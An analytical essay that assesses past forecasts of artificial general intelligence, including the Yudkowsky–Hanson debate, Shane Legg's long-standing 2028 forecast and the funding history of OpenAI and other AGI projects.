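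This is quite close to what the leading companies did. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the change from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Its designers used a type of network that was more than twenty years old, but ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger one in about a week. The computing power behind leading models then doubled roughly every six months for years. The review concludes that this would have astonished anyone who believed Yudkowsky but seemed familiar to Hanson's readers.

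The review quotes Yudkowsky's later explanation that researchers spend so much on computing because of their own "cognitive limitations", and that nothing in computer science requires it. If he is right, the desktop claim could still be true, since it concerned what a sufficiently good designer could do.

Part of it can be tested. The fastest desktop processors of 2008 could do about 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, has eight billion parameters and needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each word fragment. With its parameters compressed to four gigabytes, it would fit on a well-equipped 2008 desktop and could produce at most about six fragments a second. It answers about two thirds of a widely used exam covering 57 subjects correctly, while GPT-3, with more than twenty times as many parameters, answered 44% correctly. So Yudkowsky was right that better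 methods would get much more out of modest hardware.

But the small model is nowhere near a human mind, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion word fragments, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it on the desktop would have taken more than 200,000 years. A person learns language from vastly less text, so a much more efficient method presumably exists, and someone may find it, though nobody had by December 2026. A forecaster in 2008 who left out the computation needed for training would have missed the main constraint on the field. The desktop claim may still be right about what is possible, but it was badly wrong as a guide to how AI would develop.

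### What people already know

Hanson thought an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage" (p. 342). Yudkowsky thought intelligence was the ability to learn, and that a good learner could do without most of this inheritance or pick it up quickly (pp. 403–406). In 2011 he described builders using their key insights to complete an AI, which then absorbs what it wants from the internet (pp. 453–454).

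Yudkowsky's favorite evidence came in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. Doing without centuries of human strategy made it stronger. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* supports Hanson with two harder games, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and says that the programs for both needed human data to get started. That is true of the StarCraft II program. OpenAI's Dota 2 program instead learned through self-play, although its engineers scripted some decisions and designed a detailed system of rewards.

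Language models are much better evidence for Hanson, because they are trained largely on human writing. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people with work on the data, more than it credited with work on the architecture. The review still does not name a winner, on the grounds that nobody yet knew whether language models or self-taught game-playing systems were the better guide to AGI.

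That was reasonable in 2023, but later developments favor a mixture. Companies now give models large numbers of math and programming problems and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly at math this way without studying human-written solutions, but it started from a model already trained on trillions of words. Human writing is still the foundation, and practice like AlphaGo Zero's adds most where a computer can check the result.

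Yudkowsky later made a stronger claim about this part of the debate, telling the researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson's view left no room for something like GPT-3, a single network of simple design that can do many different jobs. He said he had argued at the time that people design cars without a special brain region for it, so one general learner should be able to cover many fields. The review searched the book for this argument, did not find it, and doubts that he made the prediction.

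Page 341 supports Yudkowsky's complaint better than the review does. There, in a discussion with Yudkowsky about what an AI has to be given, Hanson calls it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. GPT-3 was not human-level, but it got surprisingly far on unlabeled text and one fairly simple architecture, and its successors have gone much further. Hanson's best defense is that internet text is hardly raw, since it is the human inheritance he was talking about, already sorted into sentences and arguments. This defense supports his view that AI needs content, but not his view of how AI would acquire it, which involved Cyc, shared standards and a great deal of patient engineering.

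Yudkowsky did predict broadly capable AI, writing that nobody would automate a job such as biological research without building something able to learn many other jobs (p. 277). But when he recounted being asked whether he used neural networks, his answer was "I think emphatically not" (p. 344). He objected that people liked them because nobody understood how they worked. Neither man's arguments in the 2008 debate would have led a reader to expect GPT-3.

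### Few insights or many

Chess is the clearest case for separating the effects of new ideas and faster machines, because old programs still run. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay against biology-based forecasts, Paul Christiano explained the design of the experiments that attributed 1995-level play mostly to hardware and 2015-level play mostly to software. They compared Fritz, the 1995 computer champion, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest versions of Stockfish because they contain neural networks, which require computing power for training before a game begins.

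The two results fit together because each doubling of computing power raises a chess program's rating by less than the one before. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, offered a toy model of this. Let the rating equal log(log C) + t, where C is computing power and t is time, with software adding a steady amount each year. If computing power grows exponentially, so that C = eᵗ, then

rate of improvement = 1/t + 1

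The first term is hardware's contribution and the second is software's. Hardware contributes more before t = 1 and software more afterward, although neither trend changes. The units are arbitrary and Steiner fitted the curve by eye, but the model shows why the answer to "which mattered more?" depends on the period, even for chess.

Researchers also dispute how far insight and computing power can be separated. Carl Shulman argued that new algorithms often work poorly on old hardware, so much software progress consists of learning to use bigger machines. Steiner answered that Stockfish beats old programs even on old computers, except those too old to fit it in memory. Mark Xu suggested reconciling these views by treating each method as having a range within which more computing helps, with new methods contributing mainly by extending that range.

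Language models seem to work as Xu described. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested the best-known innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain, which left most of the improvement unexplained. They then trained LSTMs, the leading networks for text before 2017, and transformers at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, more than half of it due to the switch to transformers. The extrapolation goes well beyond the sizes they tested, so the exact figure is uncertain.

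One critic of the 2023 review thought that sending the paper that introduced the transformer back to researchers in 2008 would help them more than sending a warehouse of modern chips. But if the transformer's advantage depends on scale, researchers with 2008 computers would have seen a modest improvement and might well have moved on. The chips would have let them find out which of their existing ideas were useful.

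Yudkowsky gets some support on the number of insights, because one idea, the transformer, accounts for a large share of the gain. But he had a different kind of idea in mind. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation and found by experiment that the design worked. They had no new theory of intelligence, and nobody has since supplied one that explains why transformers do so well.

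The many small innovations that Hanson expected also appeared. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 innovations in the initial training of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if the compute for developing each innovation had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, likewise described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. But GPT-4 also used far more computing power, and most of those improvements may have been the engineering needed to use it.

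### Why a count of insights gives no date

Even a correct count would not have told anyone when to expect AGI. If N insights remain and researchers find them at an average rate of r a year, the expected wait is

years until AGI = N / r

With ten insights to go, the wait is five years if they arrive twice a year and a century if they arrive once a decade. Yudkowsky estimated how many insights were needed but never how often they would arrive. Hanson noticed this at once and replied that anyone who relies on future insights has "to ask how often such insights occur, and how many we would need" (p. 351). Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist and how soon people will find them are separate questions. He was right, and this is why his argument did not predict a date that could be checked.

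The missing rate is hard to estimate from history, because N and r have to count the same kind of insight. Insights like Pearl's work on causality might come once a decade. Insights like the entries on Barnett's list come several times a year, but if those count, far more than ten must remain. People also cannot reliably recognize a big insight when it appears. In 2017 the transformer was a better translation system, and its importance became clear only after companies had spent heavily on making it larger.

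The rate also depends on resources. Shulman noted that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and recommended that forecasters concentrate on computing. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady flow of new algorithms, so slow growth in labor doesn't make ideas unimportant. Both points make r harder to treat as a constant, because more researchers find more ideas and more computing lets them test ideas at the scale where the good ones stand out. To predict a date from the number of missing insights, a forecaster therefore has to forecast investment and hardware first, which Yudkowsky's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

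## Shane Legg's forecast of AGI around 2028

Unlike Yudkowsky and Hanson, Shane Legg gave a most likely year for AGI and a range around it. In a December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) explained why he expected roughly human-level AGI in the 2020s. He was then working at the Gatsby Unit, a center for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and had recently finished a doctorate on how to define machine intelligence mathematically. The next year he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought.

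### From supercomputers to the cortex

The post starts with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, measured on LINPACK, a standard test in which a machine solves a large system of equations. Legg extended the trend to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. These figures were for the single fastest machine in the world, though *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) took him to mean that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s computers would be commonplace by 2020. Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back AGI any longer and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms.

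Legg was optimistic about the algorithms because of what he had learned about the brain. The brain appears to use reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and comes to favor those that lead to reward. In particular, it seems to use temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of future reward by comparing it with the next one. Let V be the reward the learner expects from a situation, r the reward it gets on moving to the next situation, and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The error is then

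δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for the current situation. In the 1990s Peter Dayan, who was Legg's supervisor by 2009, helped show that dopamine-releasing brain cells fire much as δ would predict. Legg listed other features of the brain that an AI designer would recognize, such as the way it switches between habit and planning with a model of the world. Leading neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the brain's reinforcement learning worked and would understand it within ten years.

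Legg treated each finding as a hint for designers. In the comments he wrote that as hints accumulate, the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially". If each hint ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand. This goes a little further than Yudkowsky's count of missing insights, because people can observe the progress of such a search. But nobody knew how large the space was at the start, so Legg could not say how many hints would be enough.

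Legg thought the hard part would be understanding the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles most perception, language and planning. He expected little help from neuroscience on this for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would supply a substitute, "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models". These models learn to predict or produce sequences, such as speech or video, using layers that represent increasingly abstract features. He thought they might come from deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation or slow feature analysis.

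Legg had been predicting AGI in about 2025 for ten years when he tried to write down a full probability distribution. His most likely year was 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. He later traced the 2025 date to 1999 on one occasion and to about 2001 on another, but he said he encountered far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before. This new evidence did not change his most likely year, which suggests that the neuroscience supported a date he already believed.

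### What the numbers imply

Legg later described the distribution as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself then has a long tail on the late side. This suits a technology that could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive in the past. Two numbers define the curve, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm. Counting from the start of 2010, Legg's most likely year is 15 years away and his mean is 18:

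e^(μ − σ²) = 15

e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and μ about 2.83. The median is e^μ, or 17 years, which puts about half of the probability before the start of 2027. The 90% range, with 5% on each side, is e^(μ ± 1.645σ), or 9.5 to 30 years, which is roughly 2019 to 2040.

Legg's own range, 2018 to 2036, ended four years earlier, probably because he chose it differently. He may have used the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability. Because the curve is lopsided, that range does not leave equal probability on each side. It runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, which is very close to his. He also called his range a "credibility region", and statisticians often choose the shortest one.

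The upper tail of his forecast was less stable. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe. That leaves a 10% chance of AGI after 2050, while the log-normal curve leaves less than 1%. Yet at the end of 2011 he wrote that his forecast was unchanged.

### Why other experts disagreed

Carl Shulman had questioned the range in the first comment under the post. He doubted that most people with similar ability and similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give such tightly clustered predictions, and said that anyone with 90% confidence in 2018 to 2036 needed a good explanation of why the others disagreed.

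Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it for AGI and thought about the exponential growth of computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he admitted this was quite likely selection bias. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with strong expertise in both fields, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that cognitive science was unlikely to help AGI much. When Shulman asked how much of it he had seen, he said not a lot.

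This doesn't answer the objection, because a forecaster who defines the relevant expertise narrowly enough can always find that the relevant experts agree. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 timeline predictions and found that experts contradict each other, so the agreement of a few like-minded colleagues is weak evidence.

Shulman's own estimate has held up worse. In 2013 he averaged his recent median estimates and got 2083. The progress of the past few years would have surprised someone who expected AGI around then much more than someone who believed Legg. But Shulman's objection was that Legg's range was too narrow, and a single outcome can't show whether it was. Even if AGI arrives in 2030, the chance of it falling within Legg's range may have been lower than the 90% he gave.

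### The 10¹⁸ machine

When Legg wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so he was predicting an increase of more than 500-fold in a decade. In 2020 the fastest, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022. His prediction was about two years early, which is a small error for an extrapolation of that size.

His figure of 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030 looks too high for LINPACK, where the leader in late 2025 was below 2 × 10¹⁸. But LINPACK uses high-precision arithmetic that neural networks don't need. At the lower precision used for training, the 100,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 had a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, several years earlier than he forecast.

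Legg was wrong to conclude that hardware would stop being the obstacle. A machine sustaining 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about ten years to train a model with a thousand times GPT-3's training compute, and the largest models now use more than that. His qualification that faster machines help researchers find algorithms turned out to matter more than the conclusion itself. Three years before AlexNet showed how much graphics cards mattered, he also noted in one sentence that they trained deep belief networks around a hundred times faster than ordinary processors.

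### How much came from the brain

None of the methods Legg named is a main component of today's leading language models. Deep belief networks learn one layer at a time, without labels, and they helped revive interest in deep learning after 2006. Researchers largely abandoned them once they could train all the layers together. Liquid computation and slow feature analysis remained specialist topics. The first leaves most of a network's connections random and trains only the output, and the second finds properties of the input that change slowly.

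His general description held up much better. GPT-2, a many-layered generative model of sequences, appeared in 2019, within Legg's ten years. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Legg compared a language model's parameters to the synapses of the cortex, and its context window (the text it can take into account at once) to working memory. He thought the models lacked episodic memory, the fast learning of particular events that the brain assigns to the hippocampus. By this account, GPT-2 filled the cortex's role roughly on schedule, although that overstates its abilities, since it handled only text and its output soon became incoherent.

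Legg was also right that reinforcement learning was important to AGI, though many people had told him it was irrelevant. AlphaGo depended on it, and so do today's reasoning models. But its success is hard to credit to neuroscience. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning as a computing method in 1988, and neuroscientists later used it to interpret their recordings of dopamine cells. DeepSeek also trained R1 without the estimate V on which δ depends. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

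When Patel asked how he had arrived at 2028, Legg cited Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and did not mention neuroscience. He said the book had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make algorithms that could use ever more of both more valuable, so people would look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make the computing power and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

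This account fits what happened far better than the one in the 2009 post. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion word fragments, hundreds of times as much language as a person encounters while growing up. But the post does not mention the growth of data, so crediting Legg with this part depends on his memory more than twenty years later.

Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis provides better contemporary evidence. In it, as Patel pointed out, he proposed measuring intelligence partly by how well a system fills in missing words. The thesis drew on AIXI, a theoretical design by Legg's supervisor Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with an ideal predictor that weights every program that could have produced the data so far by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then adds rewards and a search through possible actions. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Legg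 told Patel that it shows how much of the problem a very good sequence predictor already solves. Companies have since built agents in much the same order, starting with text prediction and then adding reinforcement learning.

### The "proto-AGI" of 2011

On 31 December 2011, Legg said he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned, and could solve simple new problems.

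At the end of 2019, these abilities existed in separate systems. Neural networks recognized images and transcribed speech, an OpenAI robot hand had learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs. DeepMind came closest to combining them in May 2022 with Gato, a single transformer that played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of 604 tasks, but it could not process sound, and it learned mainly by imitating recorded behavior. Google's Gemini models later handled sound, images and text together, and in March 2025 the company announced a version that controls robots. The system Legg predicted arrived two to five years late, depending on how strictly one reads the list. Gato needed little computing power by later standards, so researchers could perhaps have built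 something like it by 2019, but Legg had said he expected to see such a system by then.

Legg also suggested in 2011 that one sign of AGI getting close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is a step in that direction, although those environments are small grid puzzles.

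### Is "minimal AGI" the same target?

Legg predicted in 2009 that when AGI arrived, skeptics would deny it. After Astra's release, Brockman and Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. Legg rejected their claims in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the *Financial Times*. He thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, but he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. On November 25 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

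In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

Legg's standard for "minimal" AGI is higher than the name suggests. He would first test the system on thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with full access to its internals would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. In December 2025 he could still name several, such as learning a new job over time or judging which of two cars in a picture is really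 bigger when one is farther away. A 65% chance that all such gaps will close within about a year is a bold estimate.

Legg treats this as his old forecast, and told the podcast's host that listeners could find it on his 2009 blog. In the post he wrote only "roughly human level AGI", without defining it. In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. The definition he gave Patel in 2023 is nearly identical to that of minimal AGI, so his target has been stable for at least three years. Others at his company use a stricter definition. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the new institute, which Legg co-directs, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Minimal AGI is a fair reading of the 2009 forecast, but it is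 the easiest to meet. Under the stricter definition, his current estimates point to the early 2030s, which is still within his original range.

The meaning of 2028 has shifted too. Fortune (2025) says that it has been Legg's "median forecast" for decades, but in the 2009 post it was the mean, and the log-normal curve puts the median about a year earlier. The larger change is in what the date implies as time passes. Suppose that minimal AGI was the target all along and does not arrive by the end of 2026. The original curve put 50.4% of the probability before that point and 56.9% before the start of 2028. For someone who had learned nothing else since 2009, the chance of AGI during 2027 would be

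(0.569 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.13

and the new median would fall in 2031. Legg's 65% is five times as high. He has kept the year but become much more confident about the near future, presumably because of the systems he has seen since. His 2026 estimate is in effect a new forecast, and AGI in 2027 would support it much more strongly than it would support the argument of 2009.

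## Whether AGI needs a giant organization

Legg expected investment to follow good results, but he did not ask how much money AGI would take or who could afford it. Phil Goetz, a frequent writer on the forum LessWrong, took up that question in September 2013 in *I know when the Singularity will occur* (Goetz, 2013). He predicted that an AI would begin improving itself into a superintelligence between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, because Google would build it and run it when Google's servers were least busy. Readers voted the post down, and Goetz soon added that he didn't believe all of it.

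Goetz was joking, but he did expect a very large amount of capital to go into the first AI as capable as an average person, because large investments had produced similarly ambitious firsts, such as the Moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome. He wrote that a very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but that no one did.

Goetz made three claims, which should be judged separately. He said that AGI would take a lot of capital, that Google was the company most likely to build it, and that an AI that starts big would improve itself more slowly than one that starts small.

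Goetz's evidence for the first claim is thin, because he chose two achievements known for being expensive, the Moon landing and the human genome. Samuel Langley had about $70,000 to build an airplane, most of it from the US War Department, and it fell into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew, after spending about $1,000. Even the genome is a mixed example. Celera, a private company, started eight years after the public project and finished a draft at the same time for roughly a tenth of the money, though it also used the public project's data. A Moon landing needs an enormous rocket whatever the method, so the analogy works only if AGI also needs something expensive. Goetz suggested computing power and data, but in 2013 he had little evidence that AGI would need expensive amounts of them.

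### A brain in a basement

Yudkowsky expected the opposite. In the early 2000s he wrote that his "target date" for the Singularity was 2005, and that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching it with $100 million a year. He has since disavowed much of his writing from that period, but at the 2011 debate with Hanson he still pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436). In this scenario, a team much like the AGI projects of the time adds a few deep insights to the published science, then works in private until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This follows from his belief that the field lacked understanding.

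By the early 2020s, Paul Christiano thought events had made this picture less plausible. He wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". People were now arguing about whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow to $300 trillion. He also thought scale and engineering increasingly determined how well AI performed, which left less room for a clever shortcut.

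Another commenter replied that in software, teams of about ten often beat teams of a thousand, and that OpenAI had beaten much larger rivals in roughly this way. Christiano answered that startups usually grow a great deal before they make their most impressive systems. In 2023 a reader counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and the commenter accepted this as evidence against the small-team view.

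### When OpenAI decided it needed billions

OpenAI is the best test of the two views, because its founders began with a small team and wrote to each other about money. Much of their correspondence is public only because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company. OpenAI selected many of the documents to defend itself. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle the founders' disagreements.

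*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the early emails. In May 2015 Sam Altman proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. A month later he suggested starting with seven to ten people. Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover any shortfall. Nobody had calculated what AGI would cost. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

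In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, still sounded rather like Yudkowsky. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he told Musk that they could not build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought top people produced such ideas, and that massive computer clusters were worth having but mattered less.

Sutskever changed his mind in 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2. In June he told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Large clusters had once been useful only for running many experiments at the same time, he explained, so a university lab could compete with Google. By 2017, new methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment, which could be a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle in the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed had grown by a factor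 of 10 to 100.

A month later he turned this into an argument about AGI. AI breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they were doing if they have to wait longer. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. OpenAI still lacked several key ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once they could run the right experiments. He had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

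Sutskever still believed that insights were missing, but he reached Goetz's conclusion because he had come to think that finding them required expensive equipment. This is a better argument than Goetz's analogy because it explains what the money is for.

OpenAI's account of the timing claims slightly more than the documents show. In the March 2024 post, the company says it realized in early 2017 that it would need "billions of dollars per year". Sutskever's email gives a total, not an annual figure, and a much smaller budget for the near future. He wanted to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it. In notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster. The founders told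 Musk they would eventually need $10 billion, and he predicted that donors would "run to the hills".

In an email of December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He thought the company had no chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change in resources. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports trial evidence that the founders were already fighting in 2017 over how to raise billions. The record therefore supports dating the estimate of billions in total to mid-2017 and the annual figure to 2018.

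### Sutskever's dates

In the July 2017 email, Sutskever also predicted that hardware for deep learning would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years, which would put AGI in 2023–2025 at the earliest.

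His shorter-term predictions mostly failed. He predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing theorem, consistently win programming contests and power convincing chatbots. By July 2020 only the chatbots were arguably close. The theorem and contest predictions came true five or six years late, and robotics remains unsolved. He also expected OpenAI to eliminate adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of the following month, but they are still a problem.

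Hardware improved far more slowly than Sutskever assumed. His rate implies a 10,000-fold speedup in four years, but Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 is only about 47 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 at the arithmetic used in training. Developers made up much of the difference by buying more chips, which is one reason $10 billion proved too low. He also expected AGI to come from AI agents competing with one another in simulations. Instead, language models brought most of the progress and gave OpenAI its strongest case for more money. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI told Microsoft that OpenAI's systems would grow far more powerful with more data and computing, according to the radio station AM 870 The Answer. Most people at Microsoft were skeptical, but the company invested $1 billion in 2019.

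### What AGI projects spent, then and now

Most AGI projects of that period were tiny. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects and sorted them by size, mainly by number of full-time staff. Its reconstruction of 2017, which added projects that an earlier survey had missed, looks almost the same.

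| Full-time staff, approximately | Projects in 2017 | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 28 | 30 |
| 5–15 | 21 | 23 |
| 15–30 | 15 | 13 |
| 30–50 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

The four largest AGI projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Switzerland, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Their budgets differed widely. In 2017 DeepMind spent $442 million in total, while OpenAI spent about $8 million on cloud computing, which was around a quarter of its expenses.

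The strongest public models of 2026 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were already among the four largest AGI projects, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The survey supports Goetz a little less than this suggests, because it left out most deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI. It left out Google Brain, for example, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer.

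The same year, Levin and Maas asked in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* what a Manhattan Project for AGI would look like. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peaks, which would have been roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year. No AI lab then had even a few billion dollars a year, and training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Levin and Maas thought an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale would effectively be beyond the private sector, so only a few governments could attempt it. Brockman had made a similar assumption in 2017, when he sketched OpenAI's future as a nonprofit, then a company, and finally a government project dated "when: ??".

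Private companies have reached that scale anyway. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, these would together come to about $165 billion a year, twice Apollo's peak by Levin and Maas's measure. The companies have not yet spent most of this money, and much of the computing will serve customers instead of training new models. Even so, the total is so far above Sutskever's $10 billion that Goetz's first claim looks right.

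AI companies employ far fewer people than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), while the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and Apollo about 400,000. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost of each employee at over $100,000 a month. But personnel cost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or $6.3 billion at an annual rate, and the computing commitments, spread over ten years, would cost fourteen times as much per year. Brockman misjudged this balance in January 2018, when he planned for OpenAI to have 900 employees by the end of 2020. It had roughly 120 that year, when it released GPT-3.

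Musk's prediction about donors may well have been right, but investors were willing to pay because AI began to earn money long before AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues had called this possibility a "synergy" between profit and long-term AGI research, but in 2020 they found only hints of it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August.

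### Google did not win

Goetz wrote that anyone who received a billion dollars in 2013 to start an AGI project would still be 15 years and about $299 billion behind Google. OpenAI started two years later, raised much less than a billion at first, and led the field in language models by 2020. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. Google could easily have paid for GPT-3, but it lost the lead because OpenAI was more willing to bet on a much larger language model.

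Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about OpenAI, since a small group overtook a giant because of an idea. But the idea was to use far more computing power, which soon required a giant's money. Christiano's account of startups fits these events better than Goetz's or Yudkowsky's.

Goetz could reply that he only called Google more likely than any other single company to build the first AGI. One commenter had already pointed out that this is a weak claim, comparing Google to someone with ten of the thousand tickets in a lottery, who has only a 1% chance of winning. Goetz declined to give a probability when asked. Google is still among the three leaders, so it may yet be first, but the race was clearly not over in 2013.

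Cheaper competitors have kept appearing. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. A month later it released R1, which roughly matched a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months before. But Goetz was talking about who gets somewhere first, and a follower saves a great deal by knowing what works. Followers also need more capital as they grow. *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are turning to stock markets and new investors to pay for computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn ten times as much revenue.

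### Large programs that failed

Two large government programs from the 1980s suggest that money alone is not enough to build AGI. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years trying to build computers that would reason by logic, hold conversations and translate languages. The engineers built fast parallel machines for logical inference, but nobody found much use for them, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The United States responded to the project with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as an attempt at what people now call AGI. It spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 and also failed.

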